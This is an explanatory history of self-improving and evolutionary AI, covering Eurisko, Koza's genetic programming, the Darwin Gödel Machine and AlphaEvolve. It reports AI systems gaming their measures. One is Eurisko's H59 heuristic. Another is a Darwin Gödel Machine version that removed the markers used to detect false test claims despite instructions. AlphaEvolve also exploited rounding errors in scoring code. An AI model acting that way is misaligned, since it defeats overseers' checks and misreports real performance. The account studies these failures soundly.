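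H59 is a serious problem for the idea of a seed AI. A program that improves itself needs a measure of improvement. If it can rewrite the measure, or the records the measure depends on, it can raise its score without getting better. A person can put the measure out of its reach, but then the program can improve only in ways the measure captures. Lenat protected the measure and also reviewed the results every morning. Both precautions depended on his understanding what the program was doing, which would be much harder if it became more intelligent than he was.

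In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) took up a broader version of this problem, which was how to build a self-improving AI that would help people and not harm them. He rejected any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence, because it would fail in the long term, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force. Lenat's protected code would not have satisfied him, since it worked only as long as Eurisko could not find a way around it. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would understand what its programmers intended and ideally do the right thing even if they were all mistaken about it. He had no working program to show that this was possible, whereas Lenat's crude solution had worked in a real one.

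### What the technical critics found

The main published criticism concerned Eurisko's predecessor, AM. In *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in August 1984, Ritchie and Hanna complained that much AI research consisted of building large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which gave other researchers nothing stable to build on. Their example was AM, whose performance was impressive but whose techniques they found "somewhat obscure".

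The next article in that volume, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, was a kind of answer. In it, Lenat and Brown conceded that learning new heuristics had turned out to be much harder than expected and that AM's success had depended on how it represented its concepts. They even asked where the meaning of a program's discoveries "really resides", since a person has to interpret what is only a piece of code as mathematics.

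Lenat had given an example of this dependence the year before. AM had a short test for a "set of sets", which checked that something was a set and that each of its elements was also a set. AM could replace "set" with "list" throughout and get a sensible test for a list of lists, though it had no information about why the substitution made sense.

As AM built new definitions out of old ones, they grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and simple substitutions then produced mostly nonsense. AM's progress had made further progress harder, which is the opposite of what a seed AI needs. Lenat listed four possible remedies: new ways of combining concepts, new heuristics, a new notation that shortened the definitions, or a human expert working alongside the program. He had built Eurisko to supply new heuristics. He eventually judged a new notation and a human partner to be the most powerful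 remedies, although a partner was less useful in fields that had no experts yet.

Eurisko could extend its notation, which partly answers the criticism. Lenat wrote that it defined a new kind of slot for about every seven heuristics it found. But Lenat had needed years to develop a notation in which useful changes were common, and nothing he published suggests that Eurisko could have replaced a bad notation with a good one.

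Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, found a more specific fault when he partly rebuilt both programs. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, examined the step by which AM arrived at numbers. AM already had a test for whether two lists were equal and had derived another for whether they were the same size. A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a function f such that

SameSize(x, y) is true exactly when Equal(f(x), f(y)) is true.

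The program found an operation that replaces every element of a list with the letter T. The lists (cat, dog, hat) and (red, green, blue) both become (T, T, T), which can stand for the number three. Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers".

Mathematicians use the same idea repeatedly. They group numbers that leave the same remainder to get clock arithmetic, and they group pairs of numbers to get fractions. But AM used CANONIZE only once. Haase found that the heuristic could recognise only a handful of ways of grouping lists, such as ignoring the order of the elements, and that it could not work on the row of Ts it had produced, because the row had no internal structure.

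Haase concluded that a discovery program can keep making discoveries only if it can build on its earlier results. AM started with 115 concepts. A method that combines two concepts can be applied to them in 115 × 115 ways, or 13,225. The program stops there unless the results can be combined in turn, in which case the next round offers about 178 million combinations. The program then needs good heuristics to choose which ones to try.

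His criticism is more useful than Ritchie and Hanna's general complaint because it identifies a fault that could be fixed. He designed his own program, Cyrano, to treat each group of lists as a proper concept, and expected it to go on to remainders and fractions, but by 1987 it had not.

Researchers also disagreed about whether anyone had learned enough from AM. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called it "a methodological failure of AI" because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. Haase thought Lenat had done unusually well in this respect, since most AI projects were abandoned after a brief moment of fame. Both had a point, because Lenat spent years explaining AM's failure, but it was his own program and few others could examine it.

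### Why the record stood for so long

By 1999 Eurisko had held Yudkowsky's record for seventeen years. This may be because few people had tried to build a seed AI, but the approach may also have been hard to take further, as Lenat's next project suggests. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter a vast amount of common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. According to White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*, Lenat originally intended Cyc to supply Eurisko with knowledge. So the person who knew Eurisko best thought it lacked knowledge about the world, and he devoted the rest of his career to providing it.

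Nobody seems to have independently reproduced the Traveller fleets or the chip designs. Haase's partial reconstruction dealt with mathematical discovery, and he soon replaced the original design with his own. Lenat kept the source code to himself, and when people asked for it in later decades, he said he no longer had a copy. Some programmers began to wonder whether Eurisko had ever worked as he described.

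Lenat is unlikely to have made up Eurisko's results. Its fleets won in public against opponents who had good reason to object, and Gibbons made the circuit in his laboratory. But nobody except Lenat could check how much of the work Eurisko had done, and almost the only evidence was his estimate that he deserved 60 per cent of the credit for the first fleet.

An advocate of seed AI can reply that Eurisko did not have to be powerful or independent to matter, because it showed that a program can hold rules about its own rules, change them, and work better as a result. The advocate is right on this narrow point. One example is enough to refute the belief that a program could never add anything useful to its own methods.

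But the advocates also needed improvements to lead to more improvements, as one atom splitting in a nuclear reactor can cause others to split. Suppose that a program starts with 100 improvements and that each one leads, on average, to k more. If k is 0.5, the first 100 lead to 50, then 25, and so on, for a total of 200. If k is 0.9, the total is 1,000. The process can continue without outside help only if k is at least 1, and proving that k is greater than 0 does not show that anyone can raise it to 1.

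Lenat did not publish the figures needed to estimate k for Eurisko. He reported how many valuable new heuristics it found in mathematics, but not how many of those helped to find others. Eurisko needed his daily culling, which suggests that k was well below 1.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Yudkowsky later accepted much of this. In November and December 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson debated on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, whether a self-improving AI might suddenly become far more capable than everything else in the world. Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. It could change the rules that changed its rules, which he thought made it more recursive than human beings or natural selection. But it had stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough new ones.

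He blamed Eurisko's lack of "insight", meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities in a search. Eurisko changed itself either blindly or by following simple rules, so it could not search the possible designs quickly. In 2000 he had said that his project could match or exceed Eurisko's performance. By 2008 he was using Eurisko to explain why self-modification is not enough.

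Yudkowsky also remarked that Lenat had gone on to waste his life on Cyc. Hanson objected that Lenat had drawn a different lesson from Eurisko, namely that architecture is overrated and that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson argued that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best AI ever should take this lesson seriously. Yudkowsky replied that storing a statement in a database is not the same as knowing what it means.

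Hanson's argument relies partly on Lenat's authority, but Lenat's view also fits the details of what went wrong. Eurisko wrecked its own Lisp system because it did not know what atoms were for. Language models have since provided some support for both sides. They improved enormously by learning from a large part of what people have written, as Hanson's emphasis on knowledge would suggest. But nobody entered that knowledge by hand as statements in logic, which was Cyc's method, and Yudkowsky had been right to doubt that this method would produce a mind.

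### The recovered source code

Lenat died in August 2023. That November White_Flame, a programmer interested in early AI, was rereading Lenat's doctoral thesis and noticed that on page 337 Lenat had listed the names of AM's files and invited readers to copy them. These names were easier to search for than "AM", and searching for them led White_Flame to SAILDART, an archive of the Stanford AI laboratory's old computer system. SAILDART had kept Lenat's files behind a password until his death. His directory contained AM, Eurisko and files relating to Traveller.

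White_Flame found the code dense and often uncommented, but thought it might be complete. Another programmer, seveno4, then ran Eurisko "with almost no changes" in Medley, a modern revival of the version of Lisp Lenat had used. The instructions that seveno4 published explain how to load and start the program and choose how much of its reasoning it prints.

This settles the doubt about whether the program existed. It does not yet confirm Lenat's results, since neither programmer reported that the revived Eurisko had rediscovered a winning fleet or a useful heuristic. Someone could run it on the Traveller rules without deleting its bad ideas each morning, then repeat the run with its ability to create heuristics switched off. A modern computer should need far less time for this than Lenat's machines did. If the files are complete, these runs could measure how much Eurisko contributed and how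 much it gained from changing its own rules.

Yudkowsky's thousand programmers have not appeared. The revived version had 13 sets of changes when its page was archived, and White_Flame doubted that anyone would extend the old code without completely reorganising it. Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the code long before. When another writer proposed rebuilding Eurisko in 2009, Yudkowsky said he was glad that Lenat had not published the code, because that approach led to general AI but not to safe general AI.

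### A self-modifying program of 2025

By 2025 researchers could run the kind of experiment that Lenat had not run. In May of that year, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code. It is named after the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier proposal for a "Gödel machine" that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the newer program tests each change instead.

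It starts with a simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and a short program that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. The process then repeats these steps:

1. The system picks an agent from its collection, favouring those that have scored well.
2. A language model reads a record of the agent's failures and suggests a change.
3. The agent makes the change to its own code.
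4. The system tests the new agent on a set of programming problems, and keeps it in the collection if it still works.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in published software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On another test, in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 31 per cent. The useful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for trying a problem several times and choosing the best attempt. Many of them also helped when the researchers used a different language model.

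The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never modified others. This version did worse, which is direct evidence that some of the improvements led to more improvements. Nobody has shown this for Eurisko. The researchers' system could also alter ordinary code that no one had divided into labelled pieces, because its language model could already program. Lenat had said that Eurisko kept breaking its control loops because it was poor at programming.

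But the problem that H59 exposed remains. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in which the agent claimed to have run tests it had not. They detected these false claims using special markers in the agent's records. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been told not to. As with H59, people discovered the trick by looking at how it had earned the score.

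All the agents relied on a language model that the system could not change. The program around the model became much better at using it, but most of the skill in writing code came from the model, and companies still had to train a better one separately.

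## Genetic programming and its human-competitive results

Genetic programming changes programs at random, tests the results and breeds new programs from those that score best. Unlike Eurisko, it does not use heuristics to decide which changes are worth trying. In the second half of the 1990s, John Koza and his colleagues used it to design circuits that people had previously patented. This gave advocates of general AI a more recent example than Eurisko of a machine that seemed to invent things.

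Koza had studied under Holland at the University of Michigan and made his fortune from scratch-off lottery tickets, according to a 2006 profile in Popular Science. In the 1980s engineers used Holland's genetic algorithms mainly to adjust lists of numbers, such as the pressures and pumping schedules of a gas pipeline. On a flight home from an AI conference in 1987, Koza wondered why the same process could not breed whole programs. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, credits several researchers who had bred rules or short programs earlier in the decade, and notes that in 1948 Alan Turing suggested an evolutionary search for intelligent machines.

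### Breeding programs

Genetic programming usually represents a program as a tree. The tree for the formula x × (x + 1), for example, has a multiplication sign at the top with two branches. One leads to x, and the other leads to a plus sign that branches into x and 1.

Before a run, a person chooses the primitives, which are the functions, inputs and constants that can appear in a tree. The person also writes the fitness function, which scores each program. The computer then does the following:

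1. It generates a large population of random trees.
2. It runs each program and scores it.
3. It picks parents, favouring those with better scores.
4. It makes a new generation from them. Some trees pass through unchanged, some exchange branches with another tree (crossover), and a few have a branch replaced by a random new one (mutation).
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until a program is good enough or time runs out.

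Suppose the goal is a formula that gives 3, 8 and 15 when x is 1, 2 and 3. The fitness function adds up the errors, so a lower score is better. Crossover swaps the branch (x + 1) from parent A with the branch (x + 2) from parent B.

| Program | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A: x × (x + 1) | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Parent B: (x + 2) − 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| Child 1: x × (x + 2) | 3 | 8 | 15 | 0 |
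| Child 2: (x + 1) − 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 20 |

The first child is exactly right. The second is worse than both parents and will probably have no offspring. Because the computer picks the branches at random, most swaps in a real run produce children more like the second.

A lucky mutation could also have solved this problem by changing the 1 in parent A to a 2. Critics later asked whether crossover achieved anything that mutation alone could not.

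### From a wire to a patented filter

Circuits contain loops, so a tree cannot represent one directly. In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues instead treated each tree as a set of instructions for growing a circuit. They took the idea from biology, where genes direct the growth of an embryo.

One of their problems was to design a lowpass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. It had to pass everything below 1,000 hertz (cycles per second) and suppress everything above 2,000. The starting circuit contained a signal source, two fixed resistors and some plain wires that the tree could change. A small tree could change one of these wires as follows:

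1. The function at the top splits the wire in two and runs a new wire from the join to ground.
2. One branch turns the first half of the original wire into an inductor, a coil that resists rapid changes in current.
3. Another branch turns the wire to ground into a capacitor, which lets rapid changes through.
4. The last branch stops the process, leaving the second half as plain wire.

The inductor now impedes high frequencies, and the capacitor diverts much of what still gets through to ground. Each component function also has a branch of simple arithmetic that sets the component's size.

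To score a circuit, the system passed it to SPICE, a standard simulation program of 217,000 lines, and measured the output at 101 frequencies from 1 to 100,000 hertz. The ideal output was 1 volt at the low frequencies and 0 at the high ones. The system added each deviation from the ideal to the score, after multiplying unacceptable deviations by ten. At 500 hertz, for example, an output of 0.98 volts added 0.02 to the score, while 0.95 volts added 0.5. The five frequencies between 1,000 and 2,000 hertz did not count. Circuits that SPICE could not simulate, including most of the first generation, received a penalty of 100 million.

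The population was 640,000 trees, divided equally among 64 processors. In every generation, each processor sent copies of some of its fitter trees to its four neighbours so that good designs could spread.

According to Koza's 2010 review, the best circuit in the first generation had one capacitor, which filtered the signal a little. By generation 32 of one run, after about 21 million circuits, the system had a design that met the requirements at all 101 frequencies. It was a ladder of seven rungs, each with an inductor in line and a capacitor to ground. George Campbell of AT&T had patented this arrangement in 1917, and Koza judged that the evolved circuit infringed Campbell's patent.

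The team then reversed the target outputs, changed nothing else of importance, and got a highpass filter in generation 27 of one run. They used much the same method to design an amplifier, a circuit that calculates square roots, and one to steer a robot to a target in the shortest time. The resulting controller first steered the robot away from some nearby targets, because the robot could not turn sharply enough to reach them directly. The robot's total time over 72 test targets was within 2 per cent of the best possible. The team got satisfactory results on the first or second run for all six problems they described.

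Genetic programming was much less narrow than Deep Blue. Koza's group could move from designing filters to designing robot controllers by changing the primitives, the starting circuit and the fitness function, whereas Hsu's chess chips could not have designed a filter.

### Eight ways to be human-competitive

Koza wanted a standard that did not depend on AI researchers' opinions of their own work. He called a machine's result human-competitive if it met at least one of eight criteria:

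- **A.** It matches or improves on a patented invention, or could earn a patent today.
- **B.** It is at least as good as a result that a peer-reviewed journal once published as new science.
- **C.** It is at least as good as an entry in an archive kept by internationally recognised experts.
- **D.** A journal could publish it as a new result, regardless of how it was produced.
- **E.** It is at least as good as the latest human solution to an old problem that people have repeatedly improved on.
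- **F.** It is at least as good as something that counted as an achievement when first discovered.
- **G.** It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- **H.** It holds its own or wins in a regulated contest against people or human-written programs.

The 1999 book *Genetic Programming III*, by Koza and three colleagues, described 14 human-competitive results, ten of them related to patents. By December 2003 Koza's website listed 36, under the title *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming*. Of these, 23 involved patents. Eleven infringed an existing patent, ten did the same job as a patented invention without infringing, and two were new inventions. His 2010 review raised the total to at least 76, including work by many other groups.

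The criteria vary greatly in difficulty. A football-playing program qualified under H because it finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs. A machine of the 1990s can satisfy F by equaling an achievement from 1917. D is the hardest to satisfy with old knowledge because it requires something new, and the 2003 list cites it for only nine of the 36 results. Four of the nine concern quantum computing, which had few established designs to compete with.

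### Who saw a sign of general AI

Koza described his system as an "invention machine". In his first book on genetic programming, published in 1992, he made the broader claim that virtually all problems in AI can be recast as a search for a computer program, and that genetic programming can carry out the search. If both parts of this claim were true without qualification, the method could in principle produce any intelligent program. But he did not predict when it would, and he disliked such predictions. In 2001 he told MIT Technology Review, for *Origin of the Patents*, that there was "so much bogus stuff in the AI field" from people who announced what they would do before doing it.

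Other people connected Koza's field with general AI, for example in the announcement of the Stanford symposium. In his 1999 book, Kurzweil named evolutionary algorithms as one of three basic methods for building intelligent machines, along with neural networks and search. He relied more on the general method than on any of Koza's circuits.

The strongest language came from a journalist's profile in Popular Science, which announced that "the age of creative machines has arrived" and said that genetic programming had passed its "first real Turing test" on 25 January 2005, when the US Patent Office granted a patent on controllers the system had designed. The examiner did not know that a computer had done the work, but he was judging a written application that named Koza and two colleagues as the inventors. He was not trying to tell a machine from a person, and he could not ask the program any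 questions. The patent is good evidence that the design was new and useful, but it is no evidence that the system could do anything besides design.

### Koza's brain-seconds

At Stanford, Koza compared his experiments with the brain. According to the attendee's notes published by Ceptual Institute, he estimated that the brain has about 10¹² connections, each able to process information in about a millisecond. That makes 10¹⁵ operations a second, and he called that many operations a "brain-second". His experiments began to produce results comparable to human ones when they used one to three brain-seconds.

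If one processor cycle counts as one operation, the 64-processor machine that designed the filter took a little over two days to do one brain-second of computation, so a run of one to three brain-seconds would have taken between two days and a week.

Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, so a thirty-year-old's brain has done roughly 10⁹ brain-seconds of computation, hundreds of millions of times as much as a genetic programming run that designed a circuit. By 2000 Koza had a cluster of 1,000 Pentium processors that could do 30 brain-seconds a day, and it would have needed about 90,000 years to match that total.

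Exponential growth makes the comparison less discouraging than it sounds. If computing power doubled every 18 months from 2000, a machine that could do a lifetime's work in a year would have arrived around 2025. Koza's figures conflict less with Kurzweil's and Moravec's dates than his tone might suggest.

These estimates are also very rough. Moravec had counted a hundred times as many connections in the brain, which would make a brain-second a hundred times larger. A processor cycle is also not equivalent to a signal between neurons, and Koza's system spent most of its cycles running the simulator.

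A more serious problem is that the total for a lifetime covers one brain at work, while the total for a circuit covers a search through millions of candidates, almost all of which the system threw away. To evolve a mind in the same way, a computer would have to run many candidate minds for long enough to tell which were better. Running 21 million of them for only a day each would take 1.8 × 10¹² brain-seconds, or about 1,800 lifetimes.

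However, a computer need not develop a mind by evolution. Training a neural network involves calculating from each error how to adjust the network's numbers, which is much more efficient than trying random changes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, or roughly 20 human lifetimes by Koza's measure. GPT-4 knew far more facts than any thirty-year-old but was worse at many ordinary tasks. Koza was right that producing anything like a human mind would take vastly more computation than producing his circuits, but we cannot use his measure to calculate how much.

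### What people supplied

Koza and his colleagues stressed that they had given the system no significant knowledge of electrical engineering. They left out Kirchhoff's laws, which govern currents and voltages in a circuit, and the mathematics that engineers use to design filters. The 2010 review makes a similar point about other fields, such as lens design, where the primitives were only the entries in a standard optical prescription, which lists the glass, the curvature and the distance between surfaces.

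This is true only of the part of the system that proposed designs. The part that tested them contained a great deal of engineering knowledge, because SPICE calculates what a circuit will do from the physics of its components. Without it, somebody would have had to build and measure 21 million circuits. People had also chosen to make the filter from inductors and capacitors, and had defined a good filter by 101 target voltages.

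Lenat had concluded that Eurisko worked best in fields where a computer could test the ideas it generated by simulation, and Koza's list of promising areas for genetic programming includes the same condition. Many things that people do with general intelligence do not meet this condition. For example, nobody has a simulator that scores how well a program comforts a friend or chooses a scientific question worth asking.

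Genetic programming also did not carry over anything it learned from one problem to the next, whereas Eurisko kept its heuristics between tournaments. Each run started from random trees, so a run that designed a lowpass filter gave the next run no information about filters. Koza's team did this deliberately, to show that the method needed no expert knowledge, and pointed out that a practising engineer would never work that way.

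### Rediscovery and invention

When Campbell designed his filter, he did not know that a ladder of inductors and capacitors would work. Koza's team knew that a solution existed, which components it used and how well it performed. That knowledge makes a search much easier to set up, even if the computer never sees the answer. Inventors may spend years on a problem that has no solution, or look for one with the wrong parts.

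Some of the "rediscoveries" differed in design from the original inventions. When the team gave the system problems based on six circuits patented in 2000 or 2001, it matched the function of all six, but only one of its designs infringed the patent. The same thing happened with six patented lenses. Koza's explanation was that a problem usually has many solutions, and the fitness function contained only some of what the original inventors had in mind. The evolved designs could therefore be new, but they might also have faults that nobody had thought to penalise.

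The team could also select for novelty directly. In *Genetic Programming as a Darwinian Invention Machine*, Koza, Bennett and Stiffelman (1999) used a fitness function that scored both how well a filter worked and how little it resembled Campbell's ladder, an earlier design that a person had to specify as the one to avoid. The system produced a filter technically equivalent to the elliptic design that Wilhelm Cauer had invented in the 1920s, an improvement on the ladder.

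Recognising a new invention was another obstacle. When MIT Technology Review asked in 2001 how soon the system would produce something nobody had thought of, Koza laughed and said, "I imagine we have done that but we don't know it." An expert would have had to look through tens of thousands of surviving designs to find out.

The best case of invention came the next year. Many factories control temperature, pressure or speed with a PID controller, which reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Engineers still commonly set the strength of each reaction using rules that John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published in 1942. Engineers had studied the field for sixty years when Koza's system produced better rules and three controllers of a different type that also did better. These designs earned the 2005 patent.

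NASA tested another evolved design in space. Jason Lohn, who had worked with Koza and had no background in antenna design, entered the requirements for a small antenna into an evolutionary program. The program produced an antenna that he thought looked like a bent paper clip. It worked in the test chamber, and NASA launched it on the Space Technology 5 mission in March 2006.

### Hill climbing and blind search

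To show that evolution was responsible for a success, Koza needed to compare genetic programming with a simpler method. One candidate is a form of hill climbing that tries small random changes to a single design, without a population or crossover. Lenat had included hill climbing among Eurisko's methods.

In *Hill Climbing Beats Genetic Search on a Boolean Circuit Synthesis Problem* (1995), Kevin Lang found that hill climbing did better than genetic search at building a logic circuit, one of Koza's own problems. Lang suggested that, for this task, a piece of a good circuit might have no special value when transplanted into another, in which case crossover was only an elaborate kind of random change.

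Juels and Wattenberg's *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms* similarly reports that simple hill climbing did as well as the genetic method or better on the 11-multiplexer, another problem Koza had used. The 11-multiplexer is a logic circuit that uses three of its inputs to select one of the other eight.

Koza (1995) responded to Lang with a 24-page paper that he distributed at the conference on 11 July. Three months later, according to Popular Science, he watched his computer evolve its first lowpass filter. His later work on circuits showed that genetic programming could solve more than toy problems, but it left Lang's question open, because the account of the six circuits includes no test of hill climbing with the same primitives and the same number of simulations. Some of the credit for the filters may therefore belong to the clever way of growing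 circuits from trees, and to SPICE, rather than to evolution.

Kurzweil and others were optimistic about general AI partly because evolution had already produced human intelligence. If crossover contributed little in the genetic programming experiments, those experiments are weaker evidence that computers can repeat what evolution did.

Some people who expected general AI soon did not think blind evolution would produce it. Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to understand its own design and change it on purpose. In a 2007 essay, "Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)", he used standard population genetics formulas to show how slow natural selection is. A mutation that gives a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of 100,000 that spread takes about 768 generations.

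Koza's system was faster than that because it could select much more harshly than nature does, and it needed only 32 generations for the filter. But Yudkowsky's main point still applied, because the system could not analyze why a circuit had failed and could only try another change and test the result.

### Whether results grew with computing power

Koza thought faster computers would lead to more and better results, and the 2010 review tests this on his group's record. Between 1987 and 2002, the group used five computer systems and produced 28 human-competitive results.

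| Computer | Years in use | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp workstation | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| 64 PowerPC processors | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

The results also became more impressive. The first machine solved only toy problems, the PowerPC system matched twentieth-century patents, and the Pentium cluster matched twenty-first-century patents. Finally, a run of almost 29 days on the cluster produced the new controllers.

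The number of results did not rise steadily with speed. The Pentium cluster was 68 times as fast as the PowerPC system and produced the same number, though in less than half the time. The improvement in quality is more convincing, but the group was also becoming more ambitious, choosing projects whose success would count as human-competitive and looking for recent patents to match. Its software and experience improved over the same years, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from speed.

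Better results also took much more computing. Koza had told the Stanford audience that his first interesting results needed one to three brain-seconds. The six recent patents each took about 80 hours on the cluster, or some 100 brain-seconds, and the run that produced the new controllers took more than 800.

In 2010 Koza predicted that if computing power kept doubling every 18 months, an 80-hour run would take 48 minutes after ten years and less than a minute after twenty. He expected "an increasing flow" of human-competitive results. The annual awards for such results, nicknamed the Humies, provide a partial check. *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive ("HUMIE") Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014) lists the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013. Genetic programming was used by 22 of them, 13 in the first five years and nine in the second five.

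These numbers do not show the growth Koza expected, even though computers became many times faster. They do not prove that the field slowed down, because the competition has a limited number of prizes. The winners' claims became stronger in one respect, as 29 of the 42 entries claimed to be publishable as new science, a much higher share than in Koza's 2003 list. The judges accepted these claims, but two of the paper's authors had won eight of the awards between them and one had been a judge, so they had an interest in the awards' reputation.

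Popular Science expected genetic programming to become pervasive by about 2016. The technique found lasting uses, such as fitting formulas to scientific data and repairing faults in software. But neural networks benefited much more from the same growth in computing power and became the dominant method in AI.

### Evolution guided by language models

Random changes usually break a program, and longer programs can break in more ways. In the 2020s researchers found that language models trained on large amounts of code were a better source of changes, because the edits they generate are likely to make sense.

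FunSearch, an early success that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023, combined a language model with an evolutionary search. It found a new "cap set", which is a collection of points on a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. The largest cap set previously known in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch's had 512.

In May 2025 the company announced AlphaEvolve, which can work on whole files of code instead of one short function. A person provides a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results. The system then repeats these steps:

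1. It picks a program from its database, along with some other good ones for inspiration.
2. It shows them to one of Google's Gemini language models, together with their scores and a description of the problem.
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system runs the new program, scores it, and adds it to the database if it is promising.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) that works for complex numbers and needs 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. A method from 1970 needs only 46, but it does not work when the entries are themselves matrices, so programmers cannot use it repeatedly to multiply larger ones.

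DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. At Google, it found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. DeepMind reported these figures itself, but anyone can check the mathematical results.

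DeepMind's researchers tested how much each part of the system contributed. The results got worse when they switched off evolution and asked the model to improve the same starting program every time, and also when they used only a smaller language model. Evolution and the model's knowledge of code therefore both helped. Koza had no comparable test of how much crossover contributed.

The language model makes each attempt much better, but each attempt also takes much more computation. AlphaEvolve can succeed with thousands of suggestions, whereas Koza's filter took 21 million circuits. Google does not publish the size of its models, but one that uses 100 billion adjustable numbers would need about half a brain-second to write a suggestion of 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words). Two such suggestions would use as much computation as the smallest of the runs that Koza described at Stanford.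 The model can make such good suggestions only because Google had already used an enormous amount of computation to train it on what people have written. Koza was proud that his system started without human knowledge, but AlphaEvolve's success depends largely on that knowledge.

People still have to supply the problem and a reliable way to score the answers. In November 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues reported using AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. But it sometimes exploited weaknesses in the scoring program, such as rounding errors, instead of solving the problem, so the mathematicians had to write stricter tests. Eurisko had won at Traveller by finding similar loopholes.

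AlphaEvolve does not change its language model during a search, so its successes do not permanently improve the model. In January 2026 a team from Stanford, Nvidia and other institutions described TTT-Discover, which keeps training the model while it works on a single problem. They reported better results than AlphaEvolve's on some of the same mathematical problems. The training helps only with that one problem, so the system still does not accumulate experience across problems.

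Koza's system never improved the computers or software it ran on, but Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve the process that produces its models. AlphaEvolve made one frequently used calculation 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. That saving is useful at Google's scale and makes the next model slightly cheaper to train, but it doesn't make that model better at finding further savings.
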